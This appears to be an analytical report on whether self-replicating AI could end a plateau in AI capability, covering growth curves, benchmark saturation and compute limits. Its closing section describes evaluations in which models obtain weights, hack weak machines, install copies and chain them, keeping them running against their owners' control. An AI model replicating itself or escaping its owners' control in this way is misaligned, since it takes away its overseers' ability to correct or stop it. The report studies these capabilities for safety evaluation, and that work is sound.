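# Would self-replicating AI break a plateau in AI capability?

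## Why self-replicating AI might end a plateau

Self-replicating AI is AI that helps make more AI. It might start copies of itself, do the research that produces a better successor, or run the factories that make the machines AI needs. Since the 1960s, several writers have argued that this process would accelerate because the AI it produced would help make still more.

A plateau is a long period in which a stated measure of AI capability hardly rises, and AI may be heading for one. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the road from human-level AI to superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) allow that current methods could reach their natural limits by the end of the decade. When most technologies level off, further progress has to wait for people to find a way forward, but progress in AI might not have to, because AI systems could do much of that work themselves.

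### S-curves and J-curves

An S-curve is growth that speeds up, slows and levels off near a ceiling. A J-curve is growth that keeps steepening. (Economists use the same name for a dip followed by a rise, which is something else.)

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes its equation as exponential growth minus a damping term:

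rate of change of A = kA − kA²/K

A is the growing quantity, k is its growth rate without a limit, and K is the ceiling. The growth rate of A relative to its size is k(1 − A/K). While A is tiny compared with K, this rate is close to k and growth compounds. The rate falls to half of k when A reaches half of K, and approaches zero as A approaches K.

In a simple example, two quantities start at 1 and would double every year if nothing slowed them. One follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100. The other follows a J-curve, which uses the same equation without the term that slows growth, so it keeps doubling every year.

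| Year | S-curve | Gain over two years | J-curve | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 16 | 12 |
| 6 | 39.3 | 25.4 | 64 | 48 |
| 8 | 72.1 | 32.8 | 256 | 192 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 19.1 | 1,024 | 768 |
| 12 | 97.6 | 6.5 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| 14 | 99.4 | 1.8 | 16,384 | 12,288 |

In year 4 the curves are at about 14 and 16, a difference that would be hard to detect with noisy measurements. By year 14 one of them has effectively stopped rising.

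A can grow much further only if the ceiling, K, rises. Multiplying the growth rate k by ten in year 14 would still let A gain only the last 0.6. If K were raised to 1,000, A would climb from 99 to about 181 within a year and pass 900 within seven, then level off again. To turn the S-curve into a J-curve, K has to keep rising as A grows. For example, if K were always twice A, A would double every two years indefinitely. Anyone who thinks self-replication would end a plateau for good is therefore making the fairly strong claim that K would keep rising with A.

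### The argument in four premises

1. A plateau reflects a shortage of some input to AI progress, such as research labour, computing power, data or money.
2. AI systems can supply the input that is short.
3. What they supply makes more AI systems, or better ones.
4. Each round therefore puts more or better AI to work on the next round, and capability starts to climb again.

Past AI progress gives the first premise some support. Genewein and colleagues break the growth of "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for how well the software uses it) into three factors. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms let each unit of computing do about 3 times as much. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. If only spending stopped growing, the product would drop to 4.5. If hardware also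 stopped improving, it would drop to 3. Capability could then look flat, because equal gains in capability may require exponential increases in effective compute.

But a plateau can also have causes that more input would not fix. Ord lists several kinds of ceiling. Training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skill, which is a shortage of input. Neural networks or silicon chips may reach their limits, in which case the missing input is the research needed to replace them. Intelligence itself may also have limits, since even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to gain knowledge and cannot forecast every chaotic system. If this last kind of ceiling causes the plateau, the first premise is false. The first AI plateau seems unlikely to occur there, but nobody has shown that it would not occur at a ceiling nearly as hard to overcome.

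The second premise requires AI to supply the particular input that is short. A million extra digital researchers would do little for a laboratory that is waiting for chips. Genewein and colleagues pair each bottleneck they foresee with things that could relieve it, and some pairs are much stronger than others. They suggest that synthetic data, simulations and self-play could relieve a shortage of training data, and AI systems can produce all three. They also suggest that AI researchers could offset the rising difficulty of research by picking better hypotheses and needing fewer experiments. The case is weaker for evaluation. A system that improves itself needs a dependable signal of what counts as better, including at levels above human skill. AI can help to write and run the tests, but Genewein and colleagues regard making them general and safe enough as an open problem. Deliberate slowdown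 does not fit the premise, because no input is short when governments or companies decide to hold AI back. The counterforce that Genewein and colleagues give is economic and international rivalry, which comes from people.

### Three kinds of self-replication

Writers use "self-replication" for three processes that supply different inputs.

| Kind | What one round produces | Input supplied | What it uses up |
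|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Another running instance, no more capable than the original | Labour | Computing power |
| Successor building | A more capable system, or one that needs less computing power | Better methods | Research effort, experiments, data |
| Physical replication | More machines, factories and power plants | Chips, energy, equipment | Materials, land, time |

Software can be copied perfectly. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system's memory can be too, so a new instance can begin with everything the original had learned, while a human trainee begins with much less knowledge. But running more instances does not make any one of them more capable. A large group of copies might achieve more than a single instance could, as a company achieves more than an employee, but it is an open question how much near-identical minds gain by working together. Experiments in which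 AI systems copy themselves to other computers are therefore evidence about the supply of AI labour, and only indirectly about capability.

When most people talk about recursive self-improvement, they mean repeated successor building, in which each system helps make the next, with or without people in the loop. The help can be modest, and Genewein and colleagues already count software that searches for better network designs or tunes the settings of a training run as a weak form of the process, along with AI assistance with chip design. Successor building is the only one of the three kinds that raises capability directly.

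Physical replication is slower than copying software and takes more material. The usual example is a factory that builds more factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* uses this example to estimate how fast a robot economy could double in size.

The best case for breaking a plateau uses all three kinds of self-replication, because each relieves a shortage that limits another. Copying runs out of computing power. Successor building gets more out of the existing computing power, until the next improvement needs bigger experiments than the existing chips can run. Physical replication makes more chips. But relying on all three also slows progress. Ord notes that an AI system could rewrite the software wrapped around it in seconds, while designing a better training run takes months and developing a successor to today's chip-printing lithography machines takes decades. The argument therefore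 can't assume that the gains from better chipmaking would arrive at the speed of software changes.

### Where the idea came from

The theory of self-reproducing machines goes back to John von Neumann's 1948 paper *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which describes how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Common sense suggests that a machine can only build something simpler, since it must contain a full description of its product plus the equipment to carry the description out. Von Neumann's machine has three main parts. Part A builds whatever a set of instructions describes. Part B copies instructions. Part C is a controller that has A build the new machine and B copy the instructions, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. Given a description of itself, the whole assembly produces a second one, complete with instructions, that can do the same.

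If the instructions in von Neumann's design also describe another device, the machine makes that device each time it reproduces. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, traces the idea of a self-reproducing general-purpose manufacturer to this design. He also thought that a machine must exceed some minimum level of complication to make machines as complicated as itself or more so, and that below this level it can make only simpler ones. This was the point he cared about. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he told an audience in Illinois in 1949 that self-replication alone was trivial, because crystals replicate without growing more complex.

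Von Neumann's proof assumes that the machine floats in a reservoir containing large numbers of every part it needs. Much of the dispute about AI plateaus is over whether AI would have a similarly plentiful supply of the resources it needs.

The statistician I. J. Good extended the idea from building machines to intelligence. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In reaching this conclusion, he treated design skill as the only input that matters.

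In *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from December 2008, the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a bond with reinvested interest. Over thirty years at 10 per cent, a bond of 100 yields a total of 400 if the interest is set aside each year, and about 1,745 if it is reinvested. An AI that rewrites its own methods is similarly reinvesting its gains, and Yudkowsky argued that this loop should either peter out quickly or take off, with steady human-scale progress the least likely result. One commenter objected that the rate of return in his equation can take any value, so the equation is as compatible with slow growth as with fast. Another asked how he could rule out steady progress while admitting that he could not calculate the trajectory. Both objections seem right about the equation. Yudkowsky replied that human timescales are a narrow target in a wide range of possible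 speeds, which is a reasonable prior but not much more.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem and describes three possible outcomes. In a fizzle, each gain takes exponentially more work, and millions of brilliant AI researchers achieve little more than one. In combustion, AI takes over more of the economy's thinking and growth gradually speeds up. In an explosion, AI systems reinvest their gains on short timescales, without waiting for new chip factories. The outcome depends on whether each round of improvement leads to more than an equal amount of further improvement, the same threshold that determines whether a nuclear chain reaction grows.

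### The case for another S-curve

The main reply, from Genewein and colleagues, is that frictions in finite natural systems usually slow growth long before it runs away, producing an S-shaped curve. They name some frictions for AI. Digital researchers who think at great speed still have to wait for experiments, which tend to get larger. Making a better chip means handling matter, which nobody can speed up without limit.

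Genewein and colleagues describe the outcome as a race between two compounding processes, the growth in research effort from AI and the increasing difficulty of research. As a made-up example, suppose the available research effort doubles every year, while the effort needed for each further step grows 1.8-fold. After ten years, steps come almost three times as often as at the start. If the needed effort grows 2.2-fold a year instead, they come less than two-fifths as often. The two cases would look much the same early on, and the researchers warn that the gap between the rates is hard to measure at that stage and may change later.

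This reply proves less than it first appears to, because the other side mostly accepts it. Ord also expects any explosion to end on a plateau, after a stretch in which growth moves from human speed to machine speed, but he argues that a curve can cover an enormous range before it levels off. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where frictions will start to slow progress, and they think it unlikely that AI would stop near human level, at least for large groups of AI systems. The disagreement is over where the next ceiling lies and how fast AI would reach it.

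### Why the speed matters

If self-replication ended a plateau, the people responsible for AI safety would have less time to notice a dangerous system and correct it. Ord considers a simple case in which the growth curve keeps its shape but progress runs ten times faster. If a laboratory released a model every six months, each release would then contain five years of progress at the old rate, and society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A rival three months behind would be the equivalent of thirty months behind at the old rate, which makes it more likely that the leader takes everything. Having AI systems build their successors also creates a distinct danger, because one system with bad aims could corrupt every system that comes after it.

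Institutions would not speed up to match AI progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the technological and political history of the last century compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They expect AI advisers to help, perhaps a great deal, but human brains and institutional timetables would still limit how fast important decisions could be made. A plateau could make this worse if governments assumed AI progress was over and stopped preparing. I. J. Good forecast that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when quoting him.

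The premises suggest an order for checking the argument. The first step is to identify what has levelled off, because a stalled test score and a stalled technology lack different things. The second is to work out what copying adds when the number of chips stays fixed. The third is to find the threshold above which building successors keeps accelerating by itself, and how fast each round can go. The fourth is to measure how strong the loop is today and check whether trials of self-improving systems support the estimate. The last is to consider the outside limits: computing power, how fast machines could build more machines, whether anyone would pay for the expansion, and whether the law would allow it.

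## Establish what has levelled off

A chart of AI progress may flatten because of how progress is measured. The test may have no hard questions left, or its scale may show steady progress as smaller and smaller gains. Self-replication can't break a plateau of that sort, because AI capability hasn't levelled off.

### Tests that run out of room

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a model gets right, which can't go above 100 per cent. In July 2025, when the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest section of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Any chart of Tier 4 scores will be nearly flat from now on, however good the models become. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two more cases. On SWE-bench, where models fix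 real bugs in open-source software, scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, where models reproduce published research from the original code and data, scores rose from roughly 20 per cent to near the maximum in fifteen months.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no maximum. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. To estimate this, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times paid, skilled professionals as they attempt software tasks, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The horizon for GPT-4 is 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and for GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes. These figures are human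 working times, and GPT-5 usually finishes much sooner than a person would. On tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeds at roughly a third, always fails at another third and gives mixed results on the rest.

Even a measure with no maximum needs tasks that the best models fail, and METR was running short of them by early 2026. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the width of that interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks. METR later labelled every measurement above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable, and in November 2026 it published results on harder ones. Without the harder tasks, METR's chart would have stopped showing differences between the strongest models, and some readers would probably have mistaken that for a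 plateau.

### The choice of scale

Progress in chess shows how much the scale used to measure it matters. A player's Elo rating rises with the logarithm of their strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose, ignoring draws, that a chess program gains 100 points a year on an opponent that never improves.

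| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

As a chess program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially and its share of games won levels off. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this example to show that the same progress can look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Ord adds that people seldom agree on which scale is the natural one, if there is one.

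Claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. This is a serious objection to claims that progress has slowed, but a weaker one to claims that it has stopped, because new models that are no better than old ones will look no better on any scale that ranks models correctly. The best evidence of a plateau would therefore be several generations of models failing to beat their predecessors on a test with plenty of room for higher scores.

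A scale can also hide a plateau. Cutting a system's failures from one in 10 tasks to one in 1,000 raises its reliability from 90 to 99.9 per cent. Eliminating the remaining failures would make the average time between them infinite, but would add only 0.1 percentage points to reliability. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would perform perfectly on the kinds of task METR uses, but it might still be unable to keep learning on the job or to learn a new skill from a few examples. Progress on those abilities could stall while the horizon kept climbing.

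### Guessing the ceiling from the early curve

Even when the measure is sound and growth is still fast, early data can't show where the S-curve will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives a family of S-curves that grow at a constant rate until they reach half their ceiling, then begin to slow. Here are three of them, each starting at 1 and doubling every year at first.

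| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 62 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 96 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 100 | 807 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 100 | 985 | 4,096 |

In year 5 the three curves are identical, so even perfect measurements could not tell them apart. Three exact measurements would be enough to calculate the ceiling of an ordinary logistic curve, because it slows very slightly from the start. But real measurements contain errors, and nobody knows in advance that AI progress will follow a logistic curve.

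Curve-fitting software will produce a ceiling anyway, and it tends to be too low. The review *Forecasting* (2020) warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. They see the same pattern in decades of failed "peak oil" predictions. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000, but production was still rising when they wrote in 2021.

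*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 9 February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and put the turning point at 6 June 2025. A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should have been below about five hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, and even the bottom of that model's error range was above that ceiling.

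In fairness, they were trying to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they accepted that exponential growth might continue. Their other model has also held up better. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", which means training a model to work through a problem before answering. They prove that a product of many S-curves with evenly spaced turning points can keep growing rapidly until the last turning point, then flatten. If AI progress works like this, a smooth trend is a series of separate inventions, and a plateau begins when the next one doesn't arrive. More labour or chips would end such a plateau only if they led to the missing invention.

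### Where the curves stand in late 2026

The plateau is hypothetical for now. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. The change in pace raises yearly growth in time horizons from less than fourfold to about tenfold.

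The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the differences between people. These results are compatible because an error that scales every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. But the doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited better people for its harder tasks, which the available data can't rule out.

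Based on these figures, a rough warning sign of a plateau would be horizons that only doubled over the next year. They would then be a fifth as long as the current trend implies. An error common to all models could not explain that gap, provided METR still had tasks long enough to measure the horizons.

Other measures mostly show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on a general capability index, METR's horizons and a mathematics index. Reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. Progress had stayed steady on the fourth measure, which is based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on those conditions in training.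 Anthropic says its exponential trends are unlikely to turn out to be S-curves, because no capability it can measure has begun to level off yet.

Most of this evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's November tests also included work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, so these results are better evidence that models are weak at this kind of work than that they have stopped improving at it.

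The strongest case against the headline curve comes from AI companies' own records. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google found in their internal work, at an 80 per cent success rate. For the same models, the projections are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a projected horizon of ten hours would correspond to about 18 minutes of real work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October.

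That should lower estimates of what current models can do in an office. It is weaker evidence of a plateau, because OpenAI's horizon was still growing and people tend to give harder jobs to better models, which could hide some of the improvement. In Anthropic's records, by contrast, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026, although a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. Neither set of records shows that progress has stopped, but both are consistent with judgement levelling off well before coding does.

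### What could cause a real plateau

Ord lists two more limits besides training data, neural networks, silicon chips and intelligence itself. One is the energy and matter within reach, since even perfect software on perfect hardware would have only a single star to draw on for a long time. That limit is too distant to explain a plateau in the next few decades. The other is a flaw in the AI that starts the process, which could stop progress before any of the other limits does. In practice, this would look much like a method that had run out of improvements.

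The table below leaves out the distant limit and adds two ordinary shortages, of research effort and compute (the computing power available to train, test or run AI). The signs and the matching with kinds of replication come from this report, not from Ord.

| Cause of the plateau | What would reveal it | Replication that could relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little research effort | Good ideas wait untested while chips stand idle; extra researchers speed things up | Copying, or successors that do better research |
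| Too little compute | Larger training runs still bring the expected gains, but developers can't get the chips or power for them | Physical replication, or successors that need less compute. Copying uses up more of it |
| Too little data | More compute adds little, while new examples of the weak skill add a lot | Copying, if the copies can produce and check examples; physical replication, if the data must come from experiments |
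| An exhausted method | More compute, data and researchers all bring little, at several companies at once; a different design does better in small trials | Successor building, if it finds a new method |
| Exhausted hardware | New generations of chips stop giving more computing per dollar or per watt | Successor building to design a replacement, then physical replication to make it. More of the same chips would help only for a while |
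| A limit in the task itself | Very different systems, and the best people, all stop at the same score | None |

Most of these tests change one input, keep the others fixed and check whether progress resumes. They can mislead when two inputs are short at once. A laboratory that lacks both researchers and chips may gain almost nothing from hiring more researchers, and wrongly conclude that it has enough of them. It would have to add both researchers and chips to discover that it was short of both.

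The last row is easy to confuse with a saturated test. When a model gets every question right, a harder test may show that it is still improving. A true limit would appear on the harder test too. Long-range weather forecasting probably has such a limit, because small gaps in the starting data grow until they make the forecast unreliable.

### A stall on work that is hard to check

In a made-up case, a company's last three models scored 60, 75 and 88 on coding. A panel of experts gave their research proposals 40, 41 and 41 out of 100. The same panel gives experienced researchers 70, so the models could still score higher. Training with ten times the compute adds one point to the proposal score, while training on 5,000 more expert-marked proposals adds six. The models have levelled off at writing research proposals because they lack data on that kind of work, while their coding scores are still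 rising.

A plateau is plausible here. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers, so every answer has to be judged. A computer can test whether a program works by running it, but judging whether a research project was worthwhile takes experts and often months. Ord suspects that performance may level off where answers can't be checked automatically. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful that AI-generated data could ease data shortages in general.

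Copies of the model could write and mark millions of proposals, but whether this ends the plateau depends on the marker's mistakes. Suppose 30 per cent of the model's proposals are good, and a copy that marks them judges correctly 60 per cent of the time. Of the proposals it approves, 39 per cent will be good. Assume that the next model, trained on the approved proposals, also writes good ones 39 per cent of the time. If the marker's mistakes are random, repeating the process raises the share of good proposals to 49 per cent, then 59, and the plateau is over. If the marker always approves the same kinds of bad proposal, the next model will write only proposals that the marker approves, so the marker will reject nothing and the share will stay at 39 per cent.

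In the second case, a thousand copies would write a thousand times as many proposals and get stuck at the same point. Letting them vote wouldn't help, because they would all make the same mistakes. The company could find out which case it is in by having experts re-mark a few hundred approved proposals after each round. If the share of good ones stops rising while the copies approve nearly everything, making more copies would waste chips.

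Successor building has a better chance, because it might find a new way to judge answers. Anthropic has tried judging with hindsight, which is easier than predicting an outcome. It took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement.

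It takes longer to find out whether decisions were right in a research project than in an afternoon of debugging. Physical replication could provide more laboratories and allow more projects to run in parallel, but each project would still have to finish before anyone could use its result. The best hope for this model family is a successor trained on real outcomes, and how soon the plateau ended would depend largely on how long those outcomes took.

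## Work out what copying alone adds

A company whose models have stopped improving can still run more copies of them. How much this helps depends on what many identical copies can do that one can't, and on how many copies the available chips can run.

### More workers of the same ability

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. Copying the file doesn't change the numbers, so a copy is no more capable than the original. Copying is often unnecessary, because one set of weights loaded onto a group of chips can handle many separate jobs at once, and each job is in effect another worker.

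Extra instances provide extra attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 7 per cent of the time. If ten instances try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. With a hundred instances, it is over 99.9 per cent. The gain shrinks if the instances all make the same mistakes, and there is no gain if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Someone also has to pick out the right answer, which is a problem for work that is hard to check.

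The same model can therefore score higher on a test if the testers allow more attempts per question. Anyone judging whether capability has plateaued should check that the number of attempts has stayed constant.

Copies can also split up a large job, but only the parts that don't depend on each other. Suppose a project would take one instance 100 days, and 90 of those days are work that copies could divide. A thousand copies would finish that part in about two hours. The project would still take about ten days, because the remaining steps have to happen in order.

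### Chips set the number of copies

The number of copies that can run at once is a simple ratio:

copies = total computing power ÷ computing power per copy

On fixed hardware, copying an AI doesn't add computing power, so more copies means less for each. A data centre that runs 10,000 instances at full speed could run 20,000 at half speed, but it would do roughly the same amount of work in a day.

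Copies of an AI could multiply exponentially only until the chips ran out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power in early 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each copy of a model needed two H100s, there would be room for about 7.5 million copies. Starting from one copy and doubling every hour, the model would fill all of that capacity in 23 hours, assuming everyone else gave up their chips. After that, new copies could appear only as fast as factories delivered new chips. Growth would therefore follow an S-curve limited by the chip supply, and faster copying would only reach that limit sooner.

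The ceiling is rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. As an example, a company might start with enough chips for 10,000 AI researchers and grow at that rate while using the same model.

| Month | Copies | Research output if no work overlaps | Research output if each doubling of copies adds only half |
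|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 20,000 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 40,000 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 21 | 80,000 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 28 | 160,000 | 16 | 5.1 |
| 35 | 320,000 | 32 | 7.6 |

The last column allows for duplicated work. Identical researchers looking at the same evidence tend to have the same ideas, and some will try things that others have already tried. The figure of one half is assumed for this example, and it is an adjustable parameter in models of the whole feedback loop. With that assumption, a 32-fold increase in copies yields less than eight times the useful research, and output doubles every twelve months instead of every seven.

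Output in both columns grows at a constant rate set by the chip industry. The 320,000 copies don't shorten the next seven months unless they work out how to produce chips faster or get more from existing ones, and then the gain comes from physical replication or successor building. Copying alone can make scarce researchers plentiful, but it can accelerate growth only briefly, while the copies use up spare chips.

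The seven-month doubling time may now be slightly too short. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. At the current rate, it doubles every nine months. If that continued, total computing power would eventually double at the same rate, and the five doublings in the table would take 45 months instead of 35.

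Efficiency gains, however, let the same hardware run more copies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If developers used all of the 4.6-fold growth to run more copies of a fixed model, the number of copies would double about every five and a half months. They could also use it to run larger models or to let each copy think for longer.

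A company can also expand its use of research agents faster than its chip supply grows for a while, by moving chips from other uses. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That can't last long. If research agents began with 5 per cent of a company's computing power and doubled their use monthly while the total doubled every nine months, they would be using all of it in about five months, leaving nothing for customers or for training new models. Someone who saw only those five months might well mistake them for the start of a J-curve.

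### What AI systems have copied without help

Companies copy their models onto additional servers every day. Researchers have tested whether a model could set up copies by itself and keep them running against its owners' wishes, which is harder.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, divides self-replication into four abilities in its *RepliBench* test: obtaining the model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there without people regaining control. The test has 20 groups of tasks, mostly in simulated versions of real services. The best of the seven models originally tested had a better than 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on the hardest versions of 9. A model could reach that threshold with a success rate of only 7 per cent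 per attempt.

Scores then rose fast on the 11 of the 20 groups that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four independent stages and each worked 60 per cent of the time, the whole sequence would work only 13 per cent of the time.

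In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested a whole replication sequence, but they gave the AI systems access to the target machine. They told each of 32 systems to replicate itself on a second computer with suitable hardware, without explaining how. Each system had ten trials. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded seven times each. One that succeeded three times was small enough to run on a good personal computer. Systems with higher scores on a general benchmark also tended to replicate more successfully.

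These results seemed to contradict reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that stronger models could manage only a few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' tests failed to bring out what the models could do, and complain that neither company described the software around its models in enough detail for anyone to check. Their explanation is plausible, although the tasks also differed. With only ten trials, seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 90 per cent. A trial also counted as a success if the copy was running separately and answered a greeting, which doesn't establish that the copy could copy itself.

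In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research filled both gaps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a machine they had not been given access to, install a working model there and, in some runs, have the new copy do the same to another machine. The table shows the share of runs that ended with a working copy on the first machine, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

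| Model | Successful runs | Success rate | Weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | Qwen3.5-122B's |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | Its own |
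| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | Its own |

The 81 per cent is the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in installing Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker model that anyone can download. Opus runs on servers that its developer controls, and it had no access to its own weights, so it could not copy itself. The new AI worker would be much worse than Opus at continuing the process. The highest rate for a model that copied itself was 33 per cent. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs, and its rate falls to 15 per cent if refusals count as failures, as they should when the question is what would happen if somebody simply asked.

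Breaking into these machines was seldom the hardest part. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy in only two. Most of the improvement over the following nine months was in moving the weights and getting the new copy to run. Ordinary progress in software work would probably bring that kind of improvement, whether or not anyone trained the models to replicate.

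A copy can also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three machines in succession, each with a different weakness, and each new copy carried on by itself from the original instruction. The chain spanned four computers on three continents and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This demonstration is poor evidence of reliability, because at 33 per cent a step, three independent steps in a row would succeed about once in 27 tries. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. At those rates, a full chain would succeed about once in a thousand tries if no copy gets a second chance.

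The researchers made the targets deliberately weak. Each machine had one simple flaw and none of the defences a real company would normally have, and the instructions specified which machine to attack. The machines also had the expensive chips that a copy needs, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, which they did not test at scale.

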